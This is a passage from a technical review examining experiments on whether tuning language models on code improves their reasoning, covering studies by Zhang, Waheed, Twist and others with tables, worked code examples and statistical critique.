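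Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) had released a preprint of *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* the year before. The table of tuning results is the same in both versions, but the preprint gives the number of instructions as 500,000 and the conference version as 400,000, which matches the sum of the parts. The *p*-values and the extra-text control are new in the conference version. Both versions report the same scores on four tests that need less reasoning, but the preprint describes "little negative impact" from code, whereas the conference version says that code may harm performance in most cases. The biggest drop was on DuReader, in which the model must copy the answer to a question from a document. Adding code to the tuning data reduced exact matches from 12.07% to 8.05%.

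### Replacing text with code in equal amounts

Zhang and colleagues came closer to the comparison needed to test the claim. They started with ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT, and kept only each conversation's opening exchange. After removing duplicates, they had 45,742 exchanges. GPT-3.5 sorted these into 10,196 that involved actual coding, 1,481 about mathematics and 34,065 others.

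They dropped the mathematics pairs, which might have improved reasoning scores directly, and randomly drew 10,196 of the remaining pairs as the text set. A third set of the same size was half code and half text. They then tuned six base models on each set and gave every tuned model the twelve tests, prompting it to reason step by step.

This design has two advantages over that of Ma and colleagues. The sets contain equal numbers of pairs, and ChatGPT wrote all the responses, so a difference in results can't be due to who wrote them.

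| Base model | Text | Half code | All code | All code minus text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1-7B | 23.2 | 25.0 | 27.9 | +4.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 26.7 | 29.2 | 30.6 | +3.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.4 | 42.9 | 42.6 | +1.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.0 | 43.9 | 52.3 | +10.3 |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 42.2 | 44.9 | 47.4 | +5.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 22.3 | 23.7 | 30.0 | +7.7 |

*Average percentage of correct answers over twelve tests. The differences are calculated from the rounded averages; the paper gives 5.5 for Qwen-1.5.*

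All six models did better with code, by 5.5 points on average. Scores rose with the share of code in every model except Llama-3, which did slightly better with half code than with all code. Zhang and colleagues also tuned the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-1 and Llama-2 on a set with 25% code. The upward trend held overall, although 50% code was not always better than 25%.

The size of the gain varies a lot, and the two largest gains, for Gemma and Mistral, may partly reflect how those models were tuned. Gemma's text-tuned version scored lower than that of Llama-1, a model from the year before, so something may have gone wrong in Gemma's text tuning that code tuning partly avoided. Zhang and colleagues tuned Mistral more lightly than the rest, with two passes over the data instead of three and a quarter of the learning rate used for the other models of its size. Both versions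 of Mistral were tuned this way, so the lighter tuning can't have produced the gain by itself, but it may have affected how large the gain was.

### Where the gains are

Zhang and colleagues break the results down by type of reasoning only for Llama-1 and Llama-2. There is no way to tell which tests were behind Mistral's 10.3 points. These are the averages for the two 13-billion-parameter models:

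| Type of reasoning | Base model | Text | Half code | All code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | Llama-1-13B | 28.6 | 34.6 | 37.2 |
| Symbolic | Llama-2-13B | 38.0 | 47.4 | 53.3 |
| Logical | Llama-1-13B | 14.7 | 19.3 | 21.8 |
| Logical | Llama-2-13B | 20.3 | 24.0 | 24.6 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-1-13B | 31.5 | 32.7 | 27.7 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-2-13B | 45.7 | 44.8 | 40.7 |

*Calculated from the scores on individual tests.*

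The symbolic scores improved most. The logical scores rose too, but mostly as the share of code went from zero to half. The arithmetic scores were best with text alone or an even mixture of text and code, and tuning on code alone lowered all four of them in both models. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, Llama-2-13B's score fell from 28.1% to 22.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that real-world math problems require a model to understand diverse intentions, which it learns better from a more varied dataset.

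The largest improvements were on tasks close to programming rather than on word problems. Llama-2-13B's score on joining the first letters of words, for example, rose from 29.1% to 54.7%. This is some evidence against the view that code teaches general procedures, because word problems require a model to split a task into steps and keep track of quantities, which programs are supposed to teach.

The average therefore depends heavily on the choice of tests. Across all twelve, the gain from code is 4.0 points for Llama-1-13B and 4.9 for Llama-2-13B. Without the four string and list tasks, it falls to 3.0 and 2.5. Without coin flips and bAbI induction as well, the code-tuned models score 0.7 and 2.2 points lower than the text-tuned ones. Four of the six remaining tests are arithmetic, so this selection is no more neutral than the original, but it does show that the overall gain isn't an improvement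 across all kinds of reasoning.

Random guessing would get half the coin-flip questions right. Llama-1-13B got 38.5% after text tuning and 49.5% after code tuning, so it rose from below chance to about chance. It could have gained that much just by giving a clear "yes" or "no" more often. Llama-2-13B rose from 52.3% to 74.7%, which is much harder to explain unless the model got better at tracking the coin.

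In an example induction item from Zhang and colleagues, the model reads that Brian is a gray rhino and that Lily is a rhino, and has to name Lily's color. The text-tuned Llama-1-13B replied that it didn't have enough information to tell. The code-tuned version gave the expected answer, gray. Code tuning raised this model's score on the task from 30.0% to 46.7%, but if many of the new correct answers were like this one, the gain came from a greater willingness to guess.

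CLUTRR, the family-relations test, is the best evidence for transfer in these results, because it is unlike programming and hard to guess. Code tuning raised Llama-1-13B's score from 7.9% to 17.4% and Llama-2-13B's from 23.4% to 30.0%. With 2,000 items, these differences are too large to come from the choice of questions alone. They could still come partly from answers that were easier to extract, since Zhang and colleagues don't report how often their answer extractor returned "none" for each model.

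### What the corrected answers can show

Zhang and colleagues argue from the corrected answers that the gain goes beyond programming skill. They had GPT-3.5 check each response for code, with these results:

| Text-tuned response (wrong) | Code-tuned response (right) | Llama-1-13B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code | No code | 1,778 | 2,591 |
| No code | Code | 359 | 224 |
| Code | No code | 83 | 63 |
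| Code | Code | 67 | 49 |
| Total | | 2,287 | 2,927 |

The two rows without code in the correct response add up to 81.4% and 90.7% of the corrections. These percentages make it unlikely that the corrections rely on programs, but they don't rule out format learning.

They also leave out the questions that the text-tuned models got right and the code-tuned models got wrong, which Zhang and colleagues don't count. We can estimate this number by multiplying the change in each test score by the number of questions in that test, adding up the results to get the net gain, and subtracting the net gain from the number of corrections. Llama-1-13B had 2,287 corrections but a net gain of only about 500 to 600 correct answers, so it lost about 1,700 to 1,800. Llama-2-13B lost about 2,100 to 2,300. Code tuning therefore lost about three correct answers for every four it gained. (The ranges reflect the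 paper's two figures for the number of coin-flip questions.)

Because so many responses changed in both directions, describing the corrections alone doesn't explain the net gain. In Llama-1-13B, 426 corrected responses contained code. Although these were a minority of the corrections, they could account for most of the model's net gain if few of the newly wrong responses contained code. We would also need to know how many responses contained code overall. If nine in ten were plain text, then about nine in ten corrections would be plain text even if code tuning had only reshuffled which questions the model got right.

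In Llama-1-13B, 36% of the corrected answers to symbolic reasoning questions contained code, compared with 6% for logical reasoning. The same breakdown for Llama-2-13B contains an error. It lists the share of corrections that went from code to plain text as at most 1.1% for every type of reasoning, but the totals above give 2.2% overall.

Zhang and colleagues also print three corrected answers from Llama-1-13B, one chosen at random for each type of reasoning. The logical example is the rhino problem. In the symbolic example, the model reverses a list by writing a line of Python and then the output it expects, since it has no interpreter. In the arithmetic example, Ryan plants two flowers a day for 15 days, and five of them don't grow. The code-tuned model gives the right answer, 25, but its working is invalid because it starts by setting *x* to 25 and then states that *x* + 25 = 30. None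 of the three is a convincing case of better reasoning, though three answers are too few to say much about thousands.

### What else differs between text and code sets

When code replaces text in the tuning data, each added code pair removes a text pair, so the rise in scores from 0% to 50% to 100% code could come from having more code or less text. If something in the text set made models worse at these tests, removing it would also raise scores. For example, ChatGPT's cautious replies might have taught the text-tuned model to decline questions like the one about the rhino. Adding code without removing text avoids this problem but increases the total amount of training, as probably happened in the experiment by Ma and colleagues.

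The two sets also cover different topics. A typical coding conversation presents a specific problem with a solution that works or doesn't. In the text set, a user might ask for three startup ideas, which has no right answer. The code-tuned model may have learned to solve specific problems and commit to an answer, and neither habit is specific to code. A better control would use text conversations that also solve specific problems, such as how to fix a leaking tap or which of two phone contracts is cheaper.

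Style is hard to separate from topic. Some responses in the code set may contain hardly any code. In one example from the paper, a user pastes in some JavaScript and asks how to support Windows, and the reply starts with a sentence about which key Windows uses. The code set therefore consists partly of technical explanations in English.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how many tokens the responses in each set contain, so response length is another uncontrolled difference. Response length in the data can affect how long the tuned model's answers are, and therefore how often they hit the token limit.

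Neither paper reports repeated training runs, so we can't tell how much of each difference is random variation in training. Zhang and colleagues tested six base models, which helps, but all six were trained on the same random sample of text conversations. If that sample was poor by chance, all six comparisons would favor code. Training on a few more samples, with two or three runs on each, would have shown whether a gap as small as Llama-3's 1.2 points is more than random variation.

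### Why the two papers disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how much code was in the tuning data. Ma and colleagues used a mix that was about three-eighths code, and adding the code raised the average of the four general tests by 0.7 points for the smaller PanGu model and 0.9 for the larger one. The closest match in Zhang and colleagues is the half-code set, and models tuned on it scored 1.4 to 2.7 points higher than those tuned on text. Both effects are small, and the PanGu gains could easily be due to chance. The large gains appear only when code replaces all the text, which Ma and colleagues did not test.

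The choice of tests also matters. Ma and colleagues did not test symbolic tasks, where the gains in the other experiment were largest, and they included legal and science questions, which depend a lot on knowledge that programming exercises don't teach. Zhang and colleagues deliberately avoided such specialist subjects.

The most informative difference between the two studies is probably how they scored the models. Zhang and colleagues let the models write out their reasoning, while Ma and colleagues compared the likelihood of fixed options. If code tuning mainly changes how a model writes its steps and delivers its answer, we would expect a clear gain in the first case and almost none in the second, which is roughly what the papers found. This result fits format learning and elicitation, but it doesn't settle the question, because code tuning could also have taught procedures that a model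 can use only when it writes out its steps. DuReader is slight evidence against a general improvement in written answers, since the models also had to write their answers there and did worse after code tuning.

The base models may have responded differently because their pre-training data contained different amounts of code. The PanGu models were pre-trained on little or no code, while Llama-1's pre-training data included code from GitHub. If tuning brings out abilities learned in pre-training, code instructions would have had less to bring out in PanGu. CodePanGu could have tested this, but there was no text-tuned version to compare it with.

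The studies also used different code data. Ma and colleagues used mostly short exercises and benchmark questions, while Zhang and colleagues used real conversations with a lot of explanation around the programs. The benefit may have come from the explanations, but swapping whole conversations can't show this because it adds the programs and the prose together. Waheed and colleagues varied the code itself in a larger comparison, as did Twist and colleagues in their 2026 study of code complexity.

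## Experiments that damage, rewrite or grade the code

Replacing text with code can show whether code tuning helps, but not which properties of the code are responsible. To find that out, researchers need to compare models tuned on code with different properties. Waheed and colleagues altered the same programs in 13 ways, such as deleting all the spaces or adding misleading comments, and tuned models on each version. Twist and colleagues sorted programs by complexity and compared models tuned on simple code with models tuned on complicated code.

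If models learn procedures from code, they should learn about as much from any version that keeps a program's steps in order. If they instead benefit from code's regular appearance, such as its indentation and recurring keywords, that appearance should matter more than whether the program makes sense.

### Thirteen versions of the same programs

In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Waheed and colleagues took programming tasks from six public datasets. They removed duplicates and any task tied to one programming language, to websites or to databases. They then had GPT-4o-mini solve the tasks in ten languages: Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP, Java, C#, C, C++, Go and Rust. The final dataset has 120,000 pairs of tasks and solutions, split evenly among the languages. They prompted GPT-4o-mini to output only code, so the responses, unlike those from ShareGPT,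 contain no prose apart from comments.

The earlier function that drops the vowels from a word and puts a dot before every other letter can illustrate the main alterations. Renaming turns `dot_consonants`, `word`, `out` and `letter` into placeholders. The program still works, but the hints in its names are gone:

```python
def var_0(var_1):
    # skip vowels, keep everything else
    var_2 = ""
    for var_3 in var_1.lower():
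        if var_3 not in "aeiouy":
            var_2 += "." + var_3
    return var_2
```

Replacing the keywords with nonsense does the opposite. The names survive, but the program no longer runs:

```
quux dot_consonants(word):
    # skip vowels, keep everything else
    out = ""
    foo letter baz word.lower():
        garply letter plugh baz "aeiouy":
            out += "." + letter
    waldo out
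```

Removing all whitespace leaves a single line, which Python can't run either:

```
defdot_consonants(word):#skipvowels,keepeverythingelseout=""forletterinword.lower():ifletternotin"aeiouy":out+="."+letterreturnout
```

Other versions change only the comments. A script can shuffle the comments within a program or replace them with comments from other programs, and GPT-4o-mini can write deliberately misleading ones:

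```python
# swapped in from another program:
# queue of nodes still to visit

# written to mislead:
# WARNING: sorts the planets by oven temperature, DO NOT add vowels
```

GPT-4o-mini also rewrote the programs as pseudocode, an informal notation that keeps loops and branches but drops the exact syntax:

```
FUNCTION dot_consonants(word)
    SET out TO empty text
    FOR EACH letter IN lowercase word
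        IF letter is not a vowel THEN
            ADD "." and letter TO out
        ENDIF
    ENDFOR
    RETURN out
```

It produced flowcharts in Mermaid, a text format for diagrams, where square brackets mark actions and braces mark decisions:

```
flowchart TD
    A[Start] --> B[Set out to empty text]
    B --> C{Letters left?}
    C -->|yes| D{Vowel?}
    D -->|yes| C
    D -->|no| E[Add dot and letter]
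    E --> C
    C -->|no| F[Return out]
    F --> G[End]
```

And it described each program as a numbered list in plain English:

```
1. Define a function named dot_consonants that takes a word.
2. Start with an empty text.
3. Go through the letters of the lowercase word in order.
4. If the letter is not a vowel, add a dot and the letter to the text.
5. Return the text.
```

The remaining versions delete or improve the comments, replace the keywords with real but unrelated foreign words, or translate the whole program into an invented programming language. Waheed and colleagues call a change structural if it affects syntax or layout, and semantic if it affects names, keywords or comments.

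| Version | Still runs? | Group | Length compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitespace removed | No | Structural | Somewhat shorter |
| Pseudocode | No | Structural | Much shorter |
| Flowchart | No | Structural | Much shorter |
| Numbered steps in prose | No | Structural | Somewhat shorter |
| Invented language | No | Structural | Somewhat shorter |
| Variables renamed | Yes | Semantic | Longer |
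| Keywords replaced (two versions) | No | Semantic | Longer |
| Comments removed | Yes | Semantic | Somewhat shorter |
| Comments swapped (two versions) | Yes | Semantic | About the same |
| Comments improved | Yes | Semantic | Longer |
| Comments made misleading | Yes | Semantic | Longer |

The 14 starting models came from five families (Qwen3, Llama 3, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and SmolLM2), had up to 8 billion parameters, and were each tuned for two passes through the data. The paper counts 3,331 experiments. Tuning each model on thirteen alterations, ten single-language sets and a few mixtures would produce only a few hundred tuned models, so the count probably includes each test of each model separately.

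### Does the structure of the code matter most?

Nearly every altered version of the code led to lower scores than the original. Structural changes lowered scores more than semantic ones, especially on math and programming tests, and the gap was wider for larger models. Waheed and colleagues suggest that performance on these tests depends more on cues from formatting and layout.

But the two groups are poorly matched. Five of the eight semantic versions change only the comments, and one of those five improves them, while every structural version changes the whole response. We would expect the bigger changes to do more harm even if structure had no special role.

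The sorting into semantic and structural changes is also debatable. The nonsense-keyword version counts as semantic, while the invented language counts as structural, even though GPT-4o-mini was told to preserve the structure, indentation and logical flow in it. Removing whitespace spoils the layout but also fuses neighboring words, so the model receives unfamiliar tokens in place of "for", "letter" and "in".

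The structural group also includes the two most successful rewrites, pseudocode and flowcharts, which often matched or beat the original programs on tests other than code generation. The larger losses in that group must therefore come mainly from the other three versions, so it is too broad to say that structural damage hurts performance.

The success of flowcharts is hard to explain by the appearance of code, because a Mermaid flowchart has few of the usual keywords and its indentation carries no meaning. It does show every loop and branch, so its success fits the view that models learn procedures from code. The result also fits elicitation, if practice with any orderly, explicit response prompts a model to use abilities it already has.

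Flowcharts and pseudocode also contain far fewer tokens than the original programs. All versions have the same number of pairs, so the models trained on flowcharts or pseudocode saw fewer tokens and still did about as well. Small models were more sensitive to such differences than large ones.

The numbered steps in prose generally gave the worst results. They keep the code's procedure in the same order, so if the model simply learned procedures, it should have gained about as much from them as from the code. This is the most direct test so far of the idea that code helps because it spells out its steps, and explicit, ordered instructions in English are apparently not enough.

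The lists of steps may have done poorly partly because they didn't match the instructions. The rewriting prompts change only the response, so the instruction probably still asked for code, such as a function in Rust, and the model learned to answer with a list. Flowcharts and pseudocode have the same mismatch but did much better, so it can't be the whole explanation. The steps also describe how to write a program ("Define a function named...") rather than how to work through a problem. Prose that solved a specific case step by step might have done better.

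### What the misleading versions show

Waheed and colleagues also grouped the versions by how easily a person could read them. The least readable group contains the versions with replaced keywords, the invented language, and swapped or misleading comments. Models tuned on these versions often did as well as those tuned on moderately readable ones, and sometimes as well as those tuned on the original code. Waheed and colleagues conclude that the models exploit surface regularities that survive the noise.

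They may have done so, but every program in this group still has its steps in the right order, so a model could also have ignored the noise and learned the procedure. A stronger test would use code that looks normal but has the wrong steps, which none of the 13 versions does. For example, moving the last line of the dot function inside the loop would make the function return after one letter. Other researchers have run this kind of test on reasoning traces.

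The result is more useful for judging the third explanation, that code data helps because it contains explanatory text. The only prose in these responses was in the comments. If that prose were the source of the benefit, replacing it with nonsense should have removed most of the benefit, but Waheed and colleagues report that it didn't. Explanatory text might still help where it exists, as in ShareGPT, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

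The evidence for all these findings is in charts. The main text illustrates them with Qwen3 models of different sizes: the 4-billion-parameter model for the comparison of structural and semantic changes, the 0.6-billion model for length, and the 8-billion model for explicit structure and readability. The appendix has charts for the other models, but the conclusions are about what "generally" or "often" happened.

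The scores also don't distinguish wrong answers from answers the scoring program couldn't read. This would be fairly easy to check, because Hugging Face hosts tuned models whose names match several of the versions, such as "remove_whitespace" and "bad_comments_docs". Anyone could give them the same math problems and count how many answers the program can read.

### Code against text in the same experiment

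Before altering the code, Waheed and colleagues compared it with text. A machine-written summary of Waheed and colleagues' conference paper gives these scores for the Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters:

| Tests | No tuning | Text | Half code | All code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge | 53.1 | 53.6 | 53.1 | 55.2 |
| Math | 55.3 | 66.1 | 58.4 | 74.5 |
| Code understanding | 57.0 | 52.9 | 54.5 | 62.1 |

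*Percentage of correct answers.*

In math, code tuning beat text tuning by 8.4 points, but text tuning alone produced more than half of the total gain over the untuned model. The model tuned on half code and half text scored well below both, which is surprising because a mixture should score somewhere between the two if text and code each taught the model something useful about math. Training on two very different kinds of response may have made the model less consistent in how it presents its answers. That would lower its scores on GSM8K and HRM8K, where an answer only counts if it matches exactly.

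The lead in the first row is just 1.6 points, and this group of tests is a weak measure of reasoning. Only LogiQA mainly tests logic. The others test everyday physical common sense (PIQA), school science (ARC and OpenBookQA), general knowledge (the non-mathematical parts of MMLU) and following instructions (IFEval).

The win rates for code tuning or the half-and-half mixture, 64% on natural-language tasks and 86% on math and code understanding, have a chance level of 50%. Both percentages match whole numbers of starting models, 9 and 12 out of 14. If they are counts of that kind, and each model were an independent coin toss, the probability of 9 or more wins would be

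$$P(X \ge 9) = \sum_{k=9}^{14} \binom{14}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{14} \approx 0.21$$

so the natural-language result could easily be luck. Twelve or more wins would have a probability of only 0.006. But if the untuned model never came first on math, the chance level would be 67%, and the probability of 12 or more wins would be 0.11. Models from the same family also tend to behave alike, so 14 models provide less evidence than 14 independent tests. The math result is encouraging, but the win rate alone doesn't settle it.

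Code tuning or the mixture always gave the best results on code generation, which is expected and isn't transfer. GPT-4o-mini both wrote the training programs and judged the results, so its judgments may have been biased toward its own style.

Waheed and colleagues call their text and code datasets parallel, but the text pairs come from OpenHermes 2.5 and are not text versions of the programming tasks. If code does better than text, the difference could therefore come from the topics or difficulty of the tasks, or from the different source of the responses. Comparisons between the altered versions of the code avoid this problem because every version starts from the same GPT-4o-mini programs. Those comparisons are the stronger part of the study, but they can't show that code is better than text.

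### Differences between programming languages

Waheed and colleagues also tuned models on one programming language at a time, with about 12,000 pairs each. Overall, the differences between groups of languages were small. Models tuned on Python often did best on natural-language tasks, perhaps because Python reads most like English. On math tasks, models tuned on scripting languages (Python, PHP, JavaScript and TypeScript) consistently did worse than the others, and those tuned on Java or Rust were often near the top.

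We would expect small differences if models learn procedures, because a loop that adds up numbers follows the same steps in Python and in Rust. The differences could also be small if models learn from the regular surface form of code, since all ten languages have brackets, keywords and nested blocks.

The paper suggests that the math advantage comes from the richer structural detail in lower-level languages. For example, a Rust program states the type of each argument, while a Python program often doesn't. But programs in lower-level languages also tend to be longer, so the advantage may come from training on more tokens. With ten languages and several tests, some language will also come first by chance, so its lead may not need an explanation.

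### Measuring the complexity of a program

Twist and colleagues wanted to know whether complicated programs teach more than simple ones. Their main measure is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976. It counts the independent paths through a program. For one function, drawn as a flowchart with $N$ boxes and $E$ arrows, it is

$$V = E - N + 2$$

The flowchart of the dot function has 7 boxes and 8 arrows, so $V = 8 - 7 + 2 = 3$. An empty word skips the loop, a vowel enters the loop but adds nothing, and a consonant enters the loop and adds a dot and a letter. You can get the same number faster by counting the decisions, here the loop and the "if", and adding one.

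Cyclomatic complexity measures branching rather than difficulty. A function that turns a month number into a name through twelve separate "if" statements is easy to follow but has a complexity of 13. The standard recursive solution to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle is harder to follow, but its complexity is only 2 because it needs a single "if".

The second measure is the number of logical lines, which leaves out comments and formatting. The dot function has six.

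Twist and colleagues built two collections of Python, JavaScript and Java programs. The first comes from CodeNet, an IBM archive of competition problems with many accepted solutions per problem. For every problem and language they picked five solutions, ranging from the least to the most complex, so that each level of complexity covers the same problems. The second, called Instruct, combines three existing code instruction datasets. It has only one solution per task, so its more complex programs belong to tasks that require them.

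Each collection has five levels of complexity and a mixed control. With the equivalent sets sorted by logical lines, there are 24 datasets of 8,087 pairs each. The text baseline is a sample of the same size from the non-code ShareGPT data of Zhang and colleagues.

| Level | CodeNet: complexity | CodeNet: lines | Instruct: complexity | Instruct: lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 7.79 | 37.67 | 0.63 | 8.35 |
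| Low | 9.91 | 44.65 | 0.69 | 8.26 |
| Middle | 13.99 | 58.81 | 2.00 | 10.76 |
| High | 20.63 | 82.50 | 3.89 | 15.25 |
| Highest | 43.03 | 169.67 | 11.12 | 29.83 |
| Mixed | 18.84 | 76.14 | 3.78 | 15.02 |

*Averages for the datasets sorted by cyclomatic complexity.*

In CodeNet, the programs with the most complex branching are 4.5 times as long as those with the least. Sorting by number of lines instead was meant to separate length from complexity, but it produces nearly the same range of complexity, from 8.83 to 40.63. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of branching from the effect of training on longer responses.

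Another problem is that the two lowest levels of Instruct have average complexities of 0.63 and 0.69, although every function has a complexity of at least 1. At least 37% and 31% of the programs in those levels must therefore have a recorded value of 0, probably because the software measures only functions and many short scripts don't contain one. A value of 0 doesn't show that these scripts are simple, because there was nothing to measure.

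### Did code beat text?

Twist and colleagues used each dataset to tune six models: three sizes of Qwen2.5, two Llama models and Mistral-7B. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They tested the models on GSM8K, MATH500, the arithmetic set MATH401, GPQA, a smaller version of BIG-Bench Extra Hard and Humanity's Last Exam. The table leaves out GSM8K because they seem to have tested the text-tuned models on more of its questions than the code-tuned models.

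| Model | Text | CodeNet, mixed | Instruct, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.1 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.5 | 31.9 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2 | 32.6 | 34.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.6 | 21.7 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8 | 22.2 | 21.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.5 | 6.5 | 4.3 |

*Average score in percent on the five other tests, calculated from the individual results. The mixed sets are those for cyclomatic complexity.*

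Both kinds of code beat text in all six models, by 0.4 to 5.4 points. However, Twist and colleagues started from models that had already been instruction-tuned, and they give no scores from before their own tuning. The extra text may have made the models worse instead of the code making them better, so the result does not necessarily confirm what Zhang and colleagues found.

Some of the results suggest that text tuning damaged the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. After text tuning, it scored 46.8% on MATH500, while the 3-billion model scored 52.8%. A larger model from the same family should not normally do worse. After tuning on mixed code, the 7-billion model was ahead again, by about 60% to 51%. Its score was therefore about 13 points higher with code than with text, probably mostly because code tuning avoided the damage. The text data also came from the same ShareGPT material as in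 the earlier experiment, so any flaw in it would favor code in both studies.

The CodeNet results, together with those from the bare code of Waheed and colleagues, are fairly good evidence that the lead of code over text doesn't depend on detailed explanations. CodeNet solutions are bare programs, so Twist and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write text to go around each one, without seeing the program and with instructions to leave out any specifics of the code, approach or algorithm. The result would be something like "Here is a Python program that solves the task," which can't teach a model how the program works. CodeNet still beat text in all six models and beat Instruct in five. However, its programs are about five times as long as Instruct's, which may have helped.

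### Is there a best level of complexity?

Twist and colleagues conclude that models usually do best with code of intermediate complexity. One of the three middle levels had the highest average score in about 14 of the 24 combinations of a model with a set of five complexity levels. If complexity made no difference, we would expect $24 \times 3/5 = 14.4$.

All three Qwen models did best with the low level of CodeNet and the highest level of Instruct, both of which have an average complexity of around 10. Twist and colleagues take this as a sign that absolute complexity matters more than where it comes from. The probability that three models would share the same best level out of five by chance is 1 in 25, and here it happened twice. But the models belong to one family and were trained on the same samples and tested on the same questions, so a lucky sample could have lifted all three.

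Their leads over the next-best level were also only 0.2 to 0.9 points, averaged over six tests. The two lowest levels of Instruct are almost identical in complexity and length, so the difference between their scores gives an idea of how much scores vary for other reasons. Excluding Mistral, the same model's average differed between those two levels by up to 0.9 points.

One of the CodeNet sets sorted by length has an average complexity of 10.66, so it should have been the best for the Qwen models too, but it was not the best for any of them.

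Mistral behaved differently and did best with very simple or very complex code. On GSM8K, it scored 39.5%, 3.5% and 39.5% after tuning on three neighboring levels of Instruct sorted by length, with programs of 5, 10 and 16 lines. It is much more likely that the scoring program failed to parse its answers at the middle level than that Mistral lost its arithmetic skill with 10-line programs but kept it with shorter and longer ones.

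### The 83% figure and the rank correlations

The paper's headline result is that a limited range of complexity beat mixed code in 20 of 24 cases, which is exactly the rate expected by chance, since five of the six datasets were restricted. The mixed dataset typically ranked about third, while its average rank would be 3.5 if complexity didn't matter. These results therefore show no harm from mixing levels of complexity, and someone who didn't know which range to choose would have done slightly better with the mixture than with a restricted dataset picked at random.

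Twist and colleagues also report rank correlations between complexity and test scores. Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings. If $d_i$ is the difference between a dataset's place in the order of complexity and its place in the order of scores, then for five datasets without ties

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{5\,(5^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{\sum d_i^2}{20}$$

With only five items, a perfect correlation of 1 or −1 can arise by chance. Five items can be in 120 orders, so the probability of a perfect increase by chance is 1/120, and so is that of a perfect decrease. Six models, six tests and four sets of levels give 144 correlations, so we would expect $144 \times 2/120 = 2.4$ perfect ones by chance. There are four, two in each direction.

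The measure also ignores the size of the differences. One of the perfect decreases is Llama-3.1-8B's score on Humanity's Last Exam, which fell from 2.4% to 1.9%. Twist and colleagues cite near-perfect negative correlations for the Llama models as evidence that complex code can harm reasoning. Of the 24 correlations between cyclomatic complexity and the Llama scores, three are −0.9 or lower, and chance alone would produce about one. This is weak evidence at most, especially because they singled out the Llama models after seeing the results.

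Their significance test makes such correlations look stronger than they are, because the SciPy function they used defaults to an approximation meant for large samples. For five points and a correlation of 0.9, it gives a *p*-value of about 0.04, below their threshold of 0.05. Counting the possible orders gives the exact value, $10/120 \approx 0.08$, which is above the threshold.

### Testing the choice of complexity fairly

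The 83% figure comes from picking the best of five datasets after seeing all the scores. A developer would have to pick a range before knowing how well it works. A fair test would use one set of tasks to choose the range and other tasks to compare it with mixed code.

The published scores allow a rough version of this. For each model and set of levels, we choose the range with the highest total on the three tests that aren't purely mathematical (GPQA, BIG-Bench Extra Hard and Humanity's Last Exam), then compare it with the mixed dataset on GSM8K, MATH401 and MATH500. The chosen range wins 11 times and loses 11 times. In the other two cases, either the totals are equal or two ranges tie for selection. If we instead choose the range on the mathematical tests and compare on the other three, it wins 10 times and loses 12. So the range that looks best on one group of tests beats mixed code on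 the other group no more than half the time.

The best range might still carry over between more similar tests, such as two sets of word problems. Detecting that would take several training runs per dataset, so that one lucky run doesn't determine which range looks best. The datasets should also have equal numbers of response tokens, because otherwise complex code has the advantage of being longer. Each range should be compared with several mixed samples instead of one.

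## Training models to predict what programs do

A code instruction pair shows a finished program but not what happens when it runs. In the function that puts dots before consonants, the variable `out` grows letter by letter, but its intermediate values don't appear in the text. In *Teaching LLM to Reason* (2025), models did about 20% worse at predicting the results of small test cases than at writing code for the same easy programming problems. Software engineers who can write the code rarely get such predictions wrong.

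Execution prediction exercises train models to work out what a program does. They aren't strictly code instruction data, because the program is in the instruction and the response is a plain-language explanation. If this training improves reasoning, then programs are a good source of reasoning exercises, but learning to write code might still have no effect on reasoning.

### One function in both directions

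Suppose someone saves a fixed amount every week but spends 10 dollars of the savings every third week. This function counts the weeks until they reach their goal:

```python
def weeks_to_save(goal, weekly):
    saved = 0
    weeks = 0
    while saved < goal:
        weeks += 1
        saved += weekly
        if weeks % 3 == 0:
            saved -= 10
    return weeks
```

In output prediction, the model gets the function and an input, such as a goal of 60 and weekly savings of 20. A good response would go through the loop:

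1. After week 1, the savings are 20. This is below 60, so the loop continues.
2. After week 2, they are 40.
3. In week 3 they reach 60, but 10 goes out before the next check, which leaves 50.
4. After week 4, they are 70, so the loop stops and the function returns 4.

Dividing 60 by 20 gives 3, so a model that skips the steps is likely to get this wrong.

In input prediction, the model is given the function's output, here 4, and must find an input that produces it. The model might try weekly savings of 10, which give totals of 10, 20, 20 and 30. The goal must then be more than 20 and at most 30, so a goal of 25 works. This input differs from the original but is also correct, which can be checked by running the function.

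Ding, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *SemCoder*, had already trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters to predict outputs from inputs and inputs from outputs, using explanations like a programmer talking through a bug. They used only programs that run, whereas 26.9% of the 43,100 machine-written Python solutions in an earlier dataset did not. But they tested SemCoder on programming tasks, so their results don't show whether the skill transfers to other kinds of reasoning.

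### How CodeI/O builds and checks its exercises

Li and colleagues made the first large attempt to find out. They started with about 810,000 code files, mostly from an in-house pre-training collection and a public set of educational Python code. DeepSeek-V2.5, a much stronger model than most of those they tuned, rewrote the files as self-contained functions. For each function, it also wrote a question in English and a small program that generates random inputs. Running the functions on these inputs produced 3.5 million exercises, half on predicting outputs and half on predicting inputs. DeepSeek-V2.5 then wrote an explanation and an answer for each.

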